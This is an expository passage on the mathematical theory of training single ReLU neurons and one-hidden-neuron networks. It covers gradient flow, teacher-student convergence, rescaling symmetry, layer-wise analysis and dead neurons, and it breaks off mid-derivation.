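# Single ReLU neurons and the limits of layer-wise analysis in the theory of neural-network training

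## The one-neuron models and why theorists study them

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights arranged in many layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. Training usually changes all the layers at once, and a change in one layer affects how the others should change next. This makes training hard to describe mathematically, even though a computer carries out every step explicitly. Theorists therefore also study networks small enough to work out on paper, and two of the smallest have a single neuron.

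A neuron receives a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), multiplies each by its own weight, and adds the results to get a sum written w·x. It then applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights w = (3, 4), the input (1, 1) gives a sum of 7, and the neuron outputs 7. The input (−1, 0) gives −3, and the neuron outputs 0. The points where w·x = 0 form a flat boundary in the space of inputs. The output is zero on one side of this boundary and rises in proportion to the distance from it on the other.

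The first model is this neuron and nothing more:

x ↦ max(0, w·x)

This is the *single neuron*, and training changes only w. Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, treat it as the simplest possible nonlinear neural network. The second model multiplies the neuron's output by one further number, the output weight v:

x ↦ v·max(0, w·x)

This is the *one-hidden-neuron network*, in which training changes both v and w. The neuron is "hidden" because its output feeds another layer. Vardi and Shamir (2020) describe it as the simplest depth-two ReLU network, with w as the first layer and v as the second, in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*.

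### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Training needs a measure of failure. Given n examples, each an input xᵢ with a desired output (a label) yᵢ, the squared loss of a network f is

L = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The loss is zero when the network reproduces every label exactly, and an error of 2 adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 1. Some papers average instead of summing, either over the examples or over an idealised infinite supply of them.

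The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply L rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance the other way, over and over: the new w equals the old w minus η∇L(w), where the step size η is a small positive number. For the single neuron the gradient works out to

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (max(0, w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ, summing only over examples with w·xᵢ > 0

Each example pulls w along its input xᵢ, in proportion to the current error. Examples on the zero side of the boundary have no pull, however wrong their output, because a small change in w leaves that output at zero.

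*Gradient flow* is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. The weights then move continuously, following the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w). Yehudai and Shamir point out that gradient flow is not strictly an algorithm. But it approximates gradient descent in many cases and is often easier to analyse, so most exact results about one-neuron models concern it.

### Teachers and students

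In much of this theory, the labels are the outputs of a *teacher*, a network whose fixed weights the theorist chooses. The *student* is the network trained on the inputs and labels, without access to the teacher's weights. If the teacher is a single neuron with weights u, the labels are yᵢ = max(0, u·xᵢ), and a single-neuron student with weights w has zero loss when w = u.

This arrangement is artificial, but it is useful because a teacher of the same form as the student guarantees that some setting of the student's weights gives zero loss. Theorists call such data *realizable*. If the student stalls at a positive loss, the cause must lie in the training, whereas on real data it may stall because no setting of its weights would do better. *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2020) also treats the harder "agnostic" case, in which the labels may bear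 any relation to the inputs, and the best one can ask is that the student come close to the loss of the best available neuron.

More than one student can reach zero loss. Suppose the only example is x = (1, 0) with label 1. Then w = (1, 0), w = (1, 5) and w = (1, −80) all fit it, but they disagree on most other inputs. Theorists study which of them training finds under the name *implicit bias*.

### Nearly the same functions, but two layers instead of one

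The extra weight v adds only the negatives of single-neuron functions to what the network can compute. If v is positive, it can move inside the ReLU because v·max(0, w·x) equals max(0, (vw)·x), which is a single neuron with weights vw. If v is negative, the network computes the negative of a single neuron's output, which no single neuron can do unless that output is always zero. The second layer therefore doesn't let the student fit a single-neuron teacher more closely than a single neuron could.

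Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, describes the function by the direction of w, which is w divided by its length ‖w‖, and the *coefficient* q = v‖w‖, which sets how steeply the output rises along that direction. Any two settings of v and w that give the same direction and coefficient compute the same function.

Training is another matter. Write eᵢ for the error on example i, the network's output minus the label. Under gradient flow the two layers of the one-hidden-neuron network obey

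dv/dt = −Σᵢ eᵢ · max(0, w·xᵢ)

dw/dt = −v · Σᵢ eᵢ · xᵢ, again summing only over examples with w·xᵢ > 0

The equations for v and w each contain the other variable, so a large output weight v makes the input weights w move fast, and a long w makes v move fast. Both equations also contain the errors, which depend on the two layers together. The single neuron has no such coupling, because the factor multiplying the sum is always 1.

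### The rescaling symmetry

Multiplying w by any positive number c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) and the two factors of c cancel. A negative c would swap the two sides of the boundary. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, state the same fact for deep ReLU networks, that multiplying one layer by c and dividing another by c does not change any prediction.

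The example starts from w = (3, 4) and v = 2, with c = 2. The table compares the two settings before and after each takes one step of gradient descent, with step size 0.01 and a single training example with input (1, 1) and label 13.

| | Original | Rescaled with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights w | (3, 4) | (6, 8) |
| Output weight v | 2 | 1 |
| Coefficient q = v‖w‖ | 10 | 10 |
| Output for (1, 1) | 14 | 14 |
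| Output for (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| w after one step | (2.98, 3.98) | (5.99, 7.99) |
| v after one step | 1.93 | 0.86 |
| Output for (1, 1) after one step | 13.43 | 12.02 |

Before the step, the two networks gave the same output for every input. After it, one network's output has moved a little over halfway to the label, and the other's has overshot the label by almost the whole of the original error. The rescaled network also changes v twice as much as the original does, and w half as much. Wang derives the general rule for gradient flow. Written in terms of the two layers, it is that the direction of w turns at a rate proportional to v/‖w‖. That ratio is 0.4 in the original network and 0.1 in the rescaled one, so the rescaled neuron starts turning at a quarter of the speed.

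The symmetry makes theorems harder to prove. Du and colleagues point out that a network can have a tiny loss while one layer is very large and the other very small, and that a slight change to the small layer can then change the gradient drastically. Standard convergence proofs assume that the layers don't become this unbalanced and that the gradient doesn't change this sharply. The problem doesn't arise for the single neuron, which has only one unknown layer, but it does as soon as there are two. Gradient flow limits the problem by itself, because it conserves the *layer imbalance* δ = v² − ‖w‖².

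### Three senses of "layer-wise"

Because the layers of a network affect one another during training, a theorist may try to study them one at a time. "Layer-wise analysis" covers at least three ways of doing this, which rest on different assumptions, and one can fail without the others failing.

One approach is to *freeze* a layer, which means holding its weights at their starting values and training the rest. Freezing w in the one-hidden-neuron network makes hᵢ = max(0, w·xᵢ) a constant for each example. The loss becomes ½ Σᵢ (v·hᵢ − yᵢ)², a parabola in v with its lowest point at v = Σᵢ hᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ hᵢ², as long as some hᵢ is positive. However, w can then never learn the right direction. Freezing v at 1 instead leaves the single neuron, so the simpler of the two models is itself a product of layer-wise analysis.

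Freezing the first layer is partly justified because, in very wide networks, gradient descent barely changes that layer over a limited number of steps. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) reviews several proofs built on this observation. They treat the first layer as a fixed set of random functions of the input, called *random features*, and study only how the last layer combines them. The combination is linear in the trained weights, and linear problems are well understood.

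Another approach trains the layers one at a time. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, give the standard recipe: train the first layer, freeze it, train the second layer on its outputs, freeze that one, and so on. Engineers like this approach because ordinary *joint training*, which updates all layers at every step, has to carry error signals back through the whole network and keep every layer's intermediate outputs in memory. However, layer-wise training fixes an early layer's weights before the later layers exist, so it can't adjust those weights to suit the later layers.

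Theorists, by contrast, like training layers in turn because it splits one long proof into short ones. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, uses it to prove that certain deep networks can learn tasks whose labels form a hierarchy. The simplest labels depend directly on the input, and each later label depends in a simple way on simpler ones. Once the early layers have captured the simple labels, the next layer is easy to train. The theorem covers the layer-by-layer procedure, and extending it to joint training would take a further argument. Du and colleagues found that earlier work on networks with two unknown layers similarly either learned the layers separately or rewrote the weights to remove the rescaling symmetry.

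In the last sense, the layers train together, but the analyst summarises each one separately, using quantities such as the size of its weights or how far they move per step, in the hope that a few numbers per layer can stand in for millions of weights. These numbers can reveal differences between layers that a whole-network average hides. *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (2025), which examines networks that learn one task after another, compares each layer's effective step size with the threshold above which training becomes unstable. At the start of a second task, the first layer of a ReLU network was much further over its threshold than one would expect from the whole-network figures, while the second and third layers were often within theirs. A controller that lowered the learning rate only in the layers that were over their thresholds gave clearly better accuracy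 than one that used whole-network figures.

Per-layer metrics are less reliable for explaining what a network computes. *SETOL* (2025) discusses metrics that grade each layer by the spectrum of its weight matrix and then average the grades into a score for the model. It acknowledges that this averaging implicitly assumes the layers are statistically independent. The layers of the one-hidden-neuron network clearly don't satisfy that assumption. In the table above, a first layer of length 5 with an output weight of 2 computes the same function as a first layer of length 10 with an output weight of 1. A score that depends on the size of one layer would grade these two networks differently. A score that depends only on the shape of the spectrum avoids this problem, because multiplying a matrix by a constant scales its whole spectrum evenly, but averaging such scores still assumes independence.

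### Why study models this small

The first reason is that one-neuron models are difficult in the same way as large networks but can still be solved. A loss is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and small enough steps downhill lead to the bottom. Neural-network losses are not convex, even for a single neuron with one training example. Let the input be 1 and the label 1, so that L(w) = ½(max(0, w) − 1)². The loss is ½ at w = −1 and 0 at w = 1. At the midpoint, w = 0, a convex loss could be at most ¼, but this loss is ½. Frei and colleagues study the model mainly because one neuron has both non-convexity and non-smoothness (here, the kink at zero), which are two of the most common obstacles in analyzing deep networks.

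The same example can still be solved exactly. If w starts above zero, gradient flow gives dw/dt = 1 − w, so w(t) = 1 − (1 − w(0))e^(−t), which converges exponentially to the teacher's value. If w starts below zero, it never moves. The same approach works in more complicated cases, because the single neuron obeys a linear differential equation as long as the same examples stay on the active side of its boundary.

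The one-hidden-neuron network adds a kind of non-convexity that comes from multiplying the trained weights of its two layers, independently of the kink. With the same example, and w positive throughout, the settings (v, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), outputs about 1.56 and has a loss of about 0.16. The position paper *Position* (2025) argues that this layered structure accounts for much of what is interesting in deep-network training. It urges theorists to exhaust what the structure can explain before turning to nonlinear activations, and it favors models without ReLUs.

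Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare solvable models to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists solved exactly and then used to build intuition about more complicated systems. They describe the field's two main solvable models as each having only one of two kinds of nonlinearity. Deep linear networks are nonlinear in their weights but linear in their inputs, while linearised networks are linear in their weights but nonlinear in their inputs. They list solvable models with both kinds of nonlinearity as an open direction in which only a few special cases are known. The one-hidden-neuron network has both kinds, which is a good reason to study it.

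The second reason to study small models is that they can provide simple counterexamples. A claim about all depth-two ReLU networks must hold for the network with a single hidden neuron, and if it fails there, it has to be restricted. Many researchers had hoped to explain implicit bias by finding a function of the weights, such as their overall size, that training with the squared loss always minimizes among the weights that fit the data. Vardi and Shamir proved that no informative function of this kind exists for a single ReLU neuron, so none can cover ReLU networks in general.

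Theorists also use a single neuron as the teacher to test theories of training. Yehudai and Shamir, in their work on random features, asked whether the frozen-layer picture could explain learning one ReLU neuron from Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, which gradient methods are known to do. They found that it could do so only if the number of features or the size of their weights grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

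This reasoning works in only one direction, because a theorem that holds for one neuron may fail for two. A failure at width one also doesn't count against a theorem that covers only sufficiently wide networks, as many in the field do.

### The standing objection

Critics say that such models leave out whatever makes large networks interesting. Simon and colleagues report the complaint that the objects theorists understand are very primitive compared with large language models. They concede part of it, since each nonlinear toy model captures only part of the full dynamics and no common framework connects the models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) says that its own simplified models must miss some aspects of real training, perhaps important ones, and suggests that someone engineering a complex system may do better to work on that system directly. One-neuron models leave out further layers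 and any competition or sharing of work between hidden neurons. Most of the theorems also assume inputs far tidier than photographs or text.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, sensibly recommends in such cases stating what each theory controls, under which assumptions, and which phenomena it leaves out. Simon and colleagues go further and argue that understanding the building blocks is useful before anyone can explain the whole. Their examples include rules for choosing training settings as networks grow and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. These successes are real, but they came from measurements on large models and the mathematics of very wide networks. They support studying simplified models in general but provide little evidence about one-neuron models.

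Some researchers try to draw practical lessons directly from the smallest case. In *Training dynamics of A Single ReLU Neuron*, Liu trains a student with one hidden neuron, and an adjustable constant added in each layer, to copy the function max(0, x) on inputs between −1 and 1. Liu's stated aim is to gain insight into how language models train. Liu suggests that familiar techniques, such as starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, may work partly by keeping neurons from becoming permanently inactive. This guess is plausible and testable, but Liu's experiments cover only one neuron.

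## How a single neuron learns: direction and length

With simple enough inputs, theorists can follow the single neuron, whose output weight v stays at 1, through all of training. The inputs are usually standard Gaussian, meaning that each of the d numbers in x is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A teacher with weights u supplies the labels. The supply of examples is unlimited, so the loss is an average over all possible inputs. The loss then depends on w only through its length ‖w‖ and the angle θ between w and u. *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (Tian, 2017) derives the gradient in this setting. *Magnitude and Angle Dynamics in Training Single ReLU Neurons* (Lee, Sim and Ye, 2022) splits the resulting motion into an equation for the length and an equation for the angle.

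### Averages over half of the input space

Write E for an average over all inputs, counting an input as zero if it fails the stated condition. The single neuron's gradient is then

∇L(w) = E[(w·x) x, if w·x > 0] − E[(u·x) x, if w·x > 0 and u·x > 0]

The first average is over the half of input space where the student is active, and the second is over the part of that half where the teacher is also active.

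The first average is w/2, by symmetry. Replacing x by −x leaves (w·x)x unchanged, because both factors change sign, and a Gaussian input is as likely to be −x as x. The active half of the space therefore contributes half of the full average, which is w.

The second average takes a short integral. Only the part of x lying in the plane of w and u affects w·x and u·x, and the rest averages out to zero. Within the plane, put w in direction 0 and u in direction θ, and describe each input by its direction α and its distance ρ from the origin. The student is active for α between −π/2 and π/2, and the teacher for α within π/2 of θ. Both are active in a wedge running from θ − π/2 to π/2, which has an opening of π − θ. All directions are equally likely, and the average of ρ² is 2, or 1 for each of the two coordinates. From here on the teacher has length 1, which only amounts to measuring lengths in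 units of ‖u‖. The component of the average along w is

(1/π) ∫ cos(α − θ) cos α dα = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / 2π

and the component at right angles to w, on the side towards u, is

(1/π) ∫ cos(α − θ) sin α dα = (π − θ) sin θ / 2π

with both integrals taken over the wedge. Tian writes the same average as a single vector, which makes the gradient flow

dw/dt = −w/2 + [(π − θ) u + (sin θ) ŵ] / 2π

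where ŵ is w rescaled to length 1. (Tian adds up N examples instead of averaging them, so the original formulas have an extra factor of N.) The u term grows with the share of inputs on which both neurons are active, and the ŵ term reflects how lopsided those inputs are relative to w. The same flow can also be split into ½(u − w) and a correction, (sin θ ŵ − θu)/2π. The first part alone would take w straight to u, as it would for a linear neuron trained on half of the data. The correction, which vanishes at θ = 0, comes from the ReLU and bends the path.

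### The two equations

The part of dw/dt that points along w changes its length, and the part at right angles turns it. The rate of turning is the sideways speed divided by the length, so

d‖w‖/dt = ½ (g(θ) − ‖w‖), where g(θ) = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

dθ/dt = −(π − θ) sin θ / (2π‖w‖)

If the angle θ stayed fixed, ‖w‖ would settle at g(θ), the length with the lowest loss at that angle. This target length is 1 when the student points the same way as the teacher, 0.755 at 45 degrees, 0.318 at 90 degrees and 0 when the two point in opposite directions. A misaligned student gives positive outputs on many inputs where the teacher outputs zero, so its loss is lowest at a shorter length.

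Suppose two students start at 90 degrees to the teacher, one with length 0.1 and the other with length 1. This angle is realistic because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. At 90 degrees, (π − θ) sin θ / 2π is ¼, so the short student turns at 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 radians per unit of time and the long one at 0.25. The target length is 0.318 for both, so the short student grows at ½(0.318 − 0.1), or about 0.109, and the long one shrinks at about 0.341. Solving the equations numerically from these two starts gives the following results.

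| Time | Short start: angle, length, loss | Long start: angle, length, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90°, 0.10, 0.24 | 90°, 1.00, 0.34 |
| 2 | 7°, 0.61, 0.04 | 49°, 0.70, 0.12 |
| 5 | 1°, 0.91, 0.002 | 10°, 0.88, 0.010 |

The long student starts at the right length, shrinks by about 30 per cent while it is pointing the wrong way, and then grows back. The short student does most of its turning while it is still short.

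A short vector turns faster because the sideways push on w is the same at every length (0.25 for both students at the start), and an equal push turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. The push is the same because the direction of w alone decides which inputs are active, and the teacher's outputs on those inputs don't depend on the student. The student's own outputs do depend on its length, but they pull only along w. The turning rate follows the v/‖w‖ rule from the previous section with v fixed at 1. Once v is trained as well, a small w no longer guarantees fast turning. In a chain of several one-neuron layers the advantage reverses, and Lee and colleagues conclude that small starting weights make convergence slow.

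### Why the student always arrives

The two equations imply that w reaches u from every starting point except w = 0 and those pointing exactly opposite to u. The starting angle and length are θ₀ and ‖w₀‖.

When the angle θ is strictly between 0 and π, both π − θ and sin θ are positive, so dθ/dt is negative and the angle shrinks. This holds only while ‖w‖ is above zero, since a zero vector has no direction.

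However, the length ‖w‖ can't reach zero. The target g(θ) rises as θ falls, because its derivative is −(π − θ) sin θ / π. As long as w has stayed away from zero, θ has only shrunk, so the target is at least g(θ₀), which is positive. Since ‖w‖ grows whenever it is below the target, it never drops below m, the smaller of ‖w₀‖ and g(θ₀). This bound rules out a first moment at which w hits zero. The target also never exceeds 1, so ‖w‖ never exceeds M, the larger of ‖w₀‖ and 1.

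A shrinking angle might still stall at a positive value. To rule this out, rewrite the angle equation using the tangent of the half-angle:

d/dt ln tan(θ/2) = −(π − θ) / (2π‖w‖)

The right-hand side is always at most −(π − θ₀)/(2πM), a fixed negative number. The logarithm therefore decreases without bound, and θ goes to zero.

That leaves the length. Solving its equation gives

‖w(t)‖ = e^(−t/2) ‖w₀‖ + ½ ∫ e^(−(t−s)/2) g(θ(s)) ds, with s running from 0 to t

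This is a weighted average of the starting length and all the targets so far, in which the influence of old values decays exponentially. The targets approach 1, so the length does too, and w converges to u. Setting d‖w‖/dt to zero "at infinity" and solving for ‖w‖ wouldn't prove this, because it assumes that the length converges.

On the excluded ray opposite u, the sideways push and the target length are both zero, so w shrinks towards the origin like e^(−t/2) and never turns. A random start in two or more dimensions has zero probability of landing on this ray. In one dimension it happens half the time, since the only directions are the teacher's and its opposite. Starting near the ray causes only a modest delay. A student of length 1 that starts 0.01 radians from the ray shrinks to about 0.003, which speeds up its turning several hundredfold, and it turns towards u after 11 or 12 units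 of time.

Tian notes that the gradient is discontinuous at the origin. Its value there depends on the slope chosen by convention for the ReLU at zero. If that slope is zero, a student starting at w = 0 never moves. If it is positive, the first step points exactly along u. Yehudai and Shamir observe that some earlier convergence proofs relied on this by starting at exactly zero, where a single step can land arbitrarily close to the teacher. Such proofs don't carry over to ordinary random starts.

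Tian's convergence proof applies when the starting weights w₀ are closer to the teacher u than the origin is, meaning ‖w₀ − u‖ < ‖u‖. Very near the origin, this ball is approximately a half-space, so a small random start falls inside it with probability close to one half. If the start is sampled from a region wider than the teacher's length, that probability falls exponentially with d. Yehudai and Shamir's proof doesn't require a start inside the ball, because they show that the angle between the weights and u never grows. They note that if each starting weight is Gaussian with variance 1/d, the initial angle is at most 135 degrees except with probability exponentially small in d, and their theorem then guarantees convergence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, keep the Gaussian inputs but add a second neuron to both networks. They describe the one-neuron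 case as relatively well understood, which is fair for inputs like these.

### How fast, and by what route

Lee and colleagues bound each component from above and below by exponentials. Bounds of this kind follow directly from the equations and the limits m and M. For the angle,

e^(−t/(2m)) ≤ tan(θ/2) / tan(θ₀/2) ≤ e^(−(π − θ₀)t/(2πM))

and for the length,

g(θ₀) + (‖w₀‖ − g(θ₀)) e^(−t/2) ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ 1 + (‖w₀‖ − 1) e^(−t/2)

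The bounds are valid but loose. For the long student in the table, the upper bound on the angle at time 5 is 32 degrees, while the true angle is 10. The lower bound on the length is weaker still. It depends only on the starting angle and not on later turning, so it levels off at g(θ₀) = 0.318 and cannot be used to prove that the student reaches length 1. Restarting the bound at time 5, after which the angle is at most 10 degrees, raises that level to 0.985. Lee and colleagues' lower bound on the length also stays below the teacher's length unless it is restarted later in training.

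Once the student is close to the teacher, the equations simplify, and the angle and the remaining error in length both decay like e^(−t/2). This rate is the same from every permitted start, so starting with a short weight vector helps only in the early stages. The exponent contains ½ because the student is active on half of the inputs.

General convergence theorems guarantee only slow rates. Yehudai and Shamir prove that, for a wide family of symmetric input distributions, the squared distance ‖w − u‖² decays exponentially at a rate that depends on how spread out the inputs are and how far the initial weight vector is from pointing opposite the teacher. For Gaussian inputs and an initial angle of 90 degrees, even the most favourable choice of the theorem's constants gives a rate of only about 0.0002, while the true rate near the teacher is 1. The theorem proves convergence, but the equations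 are better for estimating training time.

Because dw/dt is always a combination of w and u, the student stays in the plane that contains both vectors at the start. The angle between them falls steadily but never crosses zero, since its lower bound stays positive. The student therefore turns through less than half a circle in total, so it cannot spiral.

Large oscillations are impossible too, and the length can reverse at most once, from shrinking to growing, as it does for the long student. When ‖w‖ is below its target, it grows. It can't overtake the target, because at the moment it caught up, it would be still while the target was rising. So once the length starts to grow, it keeps growing. If a real training curve wobbles, the cause must be something this model leaves out, such as finite steps, random batches of examples or other neurons.

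### Which assumptions do the work

The derivation requires only that, in the plane of w and u, all input directions are equally likely and ρ² has a finite average. Any spherically symmetric distribution with finite variance, Gaussian or not, therefore gives the same equations, except that the speed of learning is proportional to the variance. Tian found in simulations that the averaging formula still worked well for large d, up to an overall scale factor, when inputs were drawn uniformly from a cube, which is not spherically symmetric.

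Without symmetry in the input distribution, the angle between the neuron's weights w and the teacher's weights u can grow during training. Yehudai and Shamir moved the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian to (0, 1), with the teacher at (1, 0), and trained from three different starting points. The angle increased at first in these runs, though all of them eventually reached the teacher. Under gradient flow, the distance between w and u never grows, whatever the inputs. This is because the difference in outputs, max(0, w·x) − max(0, u·x), never has the opposite sign to w·x − u·x, so no example moves w further from u. But on some data the distance can stop shrinking before it reaches zero.

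The neuron so far has had no bias, a trainable constant added to w·x before the ReLU. A bias lets the boundary move off the origin, so the two equations are no longer enough, because the boundary's position also changes during training. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, analysed this case with unlimited Gaussian data and an output weight that is always at its best value. Every start still led to the teacher, but from a large starting angle the boundary moved far from the origin before returning. When they switched to a finite dataset and ordinary gradient flow, success depended strongly on the starting angle. Students that started at too large an angle from the teacher rotated away from it, and their boundaries moved out past the data. This second experiment changed both the amount of data and how the output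 weight trained, so it doesn't show which change was responsible. A plausible reason the boundaries failed to return is that a finite dataset has an edge, unlike unlimited Gaussian data.

The assumption of noise-free labels is the least important one, provided that the data are unlimited. If each label has an independent random error with mean zero, the error adds nothing to the average gradient, so w follows exactly the same path to u, although the loss can no longer reach zero. With a finite dataset, the errors don't cancel completely, and the best-fitting student usually differs slightly from the teacher.

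Several other parts of the argument therefore depend on unlimited data. With n examples, the half-space averages become sums over the inputs on the active side, and these sums jump when w turns far enough for its boundary to cross an input. In Tian's simulations, the formula became more accurate with more samples and less accurate as the angle approached 180 degrees. At such angles, the wedge where both neurons are active is thin and contains few examples. The sideways push that turns the student comes entirely from inputs in that wedge, so the estimate is noisiest when the student has furthest to turn.

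## When a single neuron gets stuck: data, bias and dead neurons

A single neuron learns to match its teacher from almost every starting point when it has unlimited inputs spread evenly in all directions. With other inputs, or with a bias, training can get stuck permanently at a positive loss even though some setting of the weights fits every label. Most of these failures come from the flat side of the ReLU, where an example contributes nothing to the gradient.

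### Dead, always-active and partly active neurons

A neuron with a bias b computes max(0, w·x + b). On a given dataset it is in one of three states. A *dead neuron* outputs zero on every input. An *always-active neuron* has w·x + b above zero on every input, so it acts as a linear function. A *partly active* neuron is active on some inputs and outputs zero on others, and the kink in the ReLU affects the fit only in this state. *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks* (Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek, 2021) defines the same states for a scalar input on an interval, calls them inactive, type-1-active and type-2-active, and adds some borderline cases.

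The gradient shows why death is permanent. If eᵢ is the error on example i, then

∂L/∂w = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ and ∂L/∂b = Σᵢ eᵢ, summing only over examples with w·xᵢ + b > 0

A dead neuron is inactive on every example, so the gradients for w and b are both zero however large the errors are. In the one-hidden-neuron network, the output weight v also stops changing, because its gradient multiplies each error by the neuron's output, which is zero. A small enough change to w and b doesn't reactivate the neuron, because strictly negative values of w·x + b stay negative. An always-active neuron still receives a gradient from every example and may become partly active again.

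A dead neuron can therefore recover only if something other than its own loss gradient moves it, such as a penalty on the weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) uses a penalty that pushes a layer's weight vectors towards unit length and right angles to one another. As the live neurons move, the penalty rotates the dead ones, and some become active again, though this is not guaranteed.

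A neuron without a bias can't die if the data are symmetric, meaning that for every input x they also contain −x. Since w·x and w·(−x) have opposite signs, the neuron is active on exactly one of the two inputs, unless both lie on its boundary. As long as w isn't perpendicular to all the data, the neuron is therefore active on half of the inputs off the boundary, and is neither dead nor always active. Gaussian inputs have this symmetry.

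Off-centre data can leave a neuron dead from the start. If every input is a list of positive numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, this happens to a neuron whose weights are all negative. It happens on a large scale in sparse autoencoders, networks with one hidden layer that researchers train to break another network's internal activity into separate features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many dead features to data whose mean μ lies far from the origin. Features whose starting weights point away from μ are dead before training begins. According to the paper's lay summary, 50 to 95 per cent of features go unused in many networks, especially in biology and vision. A trained bias can cancel the offset and bring features back, but the live features learn μ faster than the bias does, which removes much of the error that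 would have driven the bias.

### Inputs that strand a neuron

A neuron can also fail without dying. Yehudai and Shamir prove that for any standard random initialization, there are inputs of length at most 1 on which gradient descent on the single neuron almost certainly fails. Their dataset has d inputs, each with one nonzero coordinate. If the starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, the inputs can be (−1, 0, …, 0), (0, −1, 0, …, 0) and so on, with a teacher whose weights all equal −1/√d, so every label is 1/√d.

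Each input involves only one weight, so the problem splits into d one-weight problems. The student's output on input i is max(0, −wᵢ). If wᵢ starts below zero, it converges to the teacher's value. If it starts above zero, the output is zero and the example contributes no gradient. No other example affects wᵢ, so it never changes. About half of the weights start above zero. Yehudai and Shamir show that at least a quarter do, except with probability exponentially small in d, and that the loss then never falls below 1/(8d). This is a quarter of the loss on these data of a neuron that always outputs zero, which is 1/(2d).

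The inputs in this contrived dataset are all at right angles to one another, so training on one example cannot reactivate the neuron on another. Random inputs in very high dimension are nearly at right angles too. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that when the dimension is high enough relative to the number of examples, the set of active examples soon stops changing. An example that is inactive by then has no further influence on training.

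Changing the activation function can keep a neuron from getting stuck. Yehudai and Shamir prove that if the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere, gradient descent reaches the teacher from any starting point, as long as the inputs are bounded and vary in every direction. The leaky ReLU meets the slope condition because it multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. However, the guaranteed rate is proportional to γ², so with a slope of 0.01 on the negative side, it is 10,000 times slower than with a slope of 1 at the same step size.

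Well-behaved inputs aren't enough either. If the activation is periodic, like a cosine, and the inputs are Gaussian, the gradient at any given w is almost the same for every possible teacher. The differences shrink exponentially with d, so a tiny amount of noise hides them and leaves gradient descent without a useful direction. A positive result therefore needs conditions on both the inputs and the activation. Yehudai and Shamir require that the activation never decreases and that its slope is at least some positive constant just above zero, which the ReLU satisfies.

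### How much spread is enough

Their condition applies to the inputs projected onto the plane containing w and the teacher's weights u. The density of the projected inputs must be at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin, with the same α and β for every such plane. Standard Gaussian inputs in any dimension satisfy this with, for example, α = 1 and β ≈ 0.097. The stranding dataset does not satisfy it because it consists of isolated points.

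To see what the condition buys, take the rate at which w approaches u. Under gradient flow, the squared distance ‖w − u‖² falls at twice the average of

(max(0, w·x) − max(0, u·x)) · (w·x − u·x), counting only inputs with w·x > 0

As before, this product is never negative, but on the stranding dataset its average reaches zero too early. Where both neurons are active, the product equals ((w − u)·x)². These inputs fill the wedge with opening π − θ, and the spread condition guarantees that enough inputs fall in it. If ‖w‖ is at most 2 and the opening is at least δ, the average is at least

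(α⁴β / 8√2) · sin³(δ/4) · ‖w − u‖²

A wide wedge therefore gives exponential convergence. If the teacher has length 1 and the student starts less than 1 away from it, the angle stays below 90 degrees, and Yehudai and Shamir obtain

‖w(t) − u‖² ≤ ‖w(0) − u‖² · e^(−λt), with λ = α⁴β/210

For Gaussian inputs, the best choice is α = 2, which gives λ of about 0.0016. Similar results hold for gradient descent with small steps and for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a fresh random example at each step.

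The weak point is the random initialization. If each starting weight is Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), the student begins close enough with probability at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). With 100 inputs (d = 100) and τ = 0.001, this lower bound is about 0.475. Yehudai and Shamir left open whether training succeeds with probability close to 1 for inputs without spherical symmetry.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, closed most of this gap by watching the loss instead of the angle. For a student with weights w,

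L(w) = L(0) + ½E[max(0, w·x)²] − E[max(0, w·x) · max(0, u·x)]

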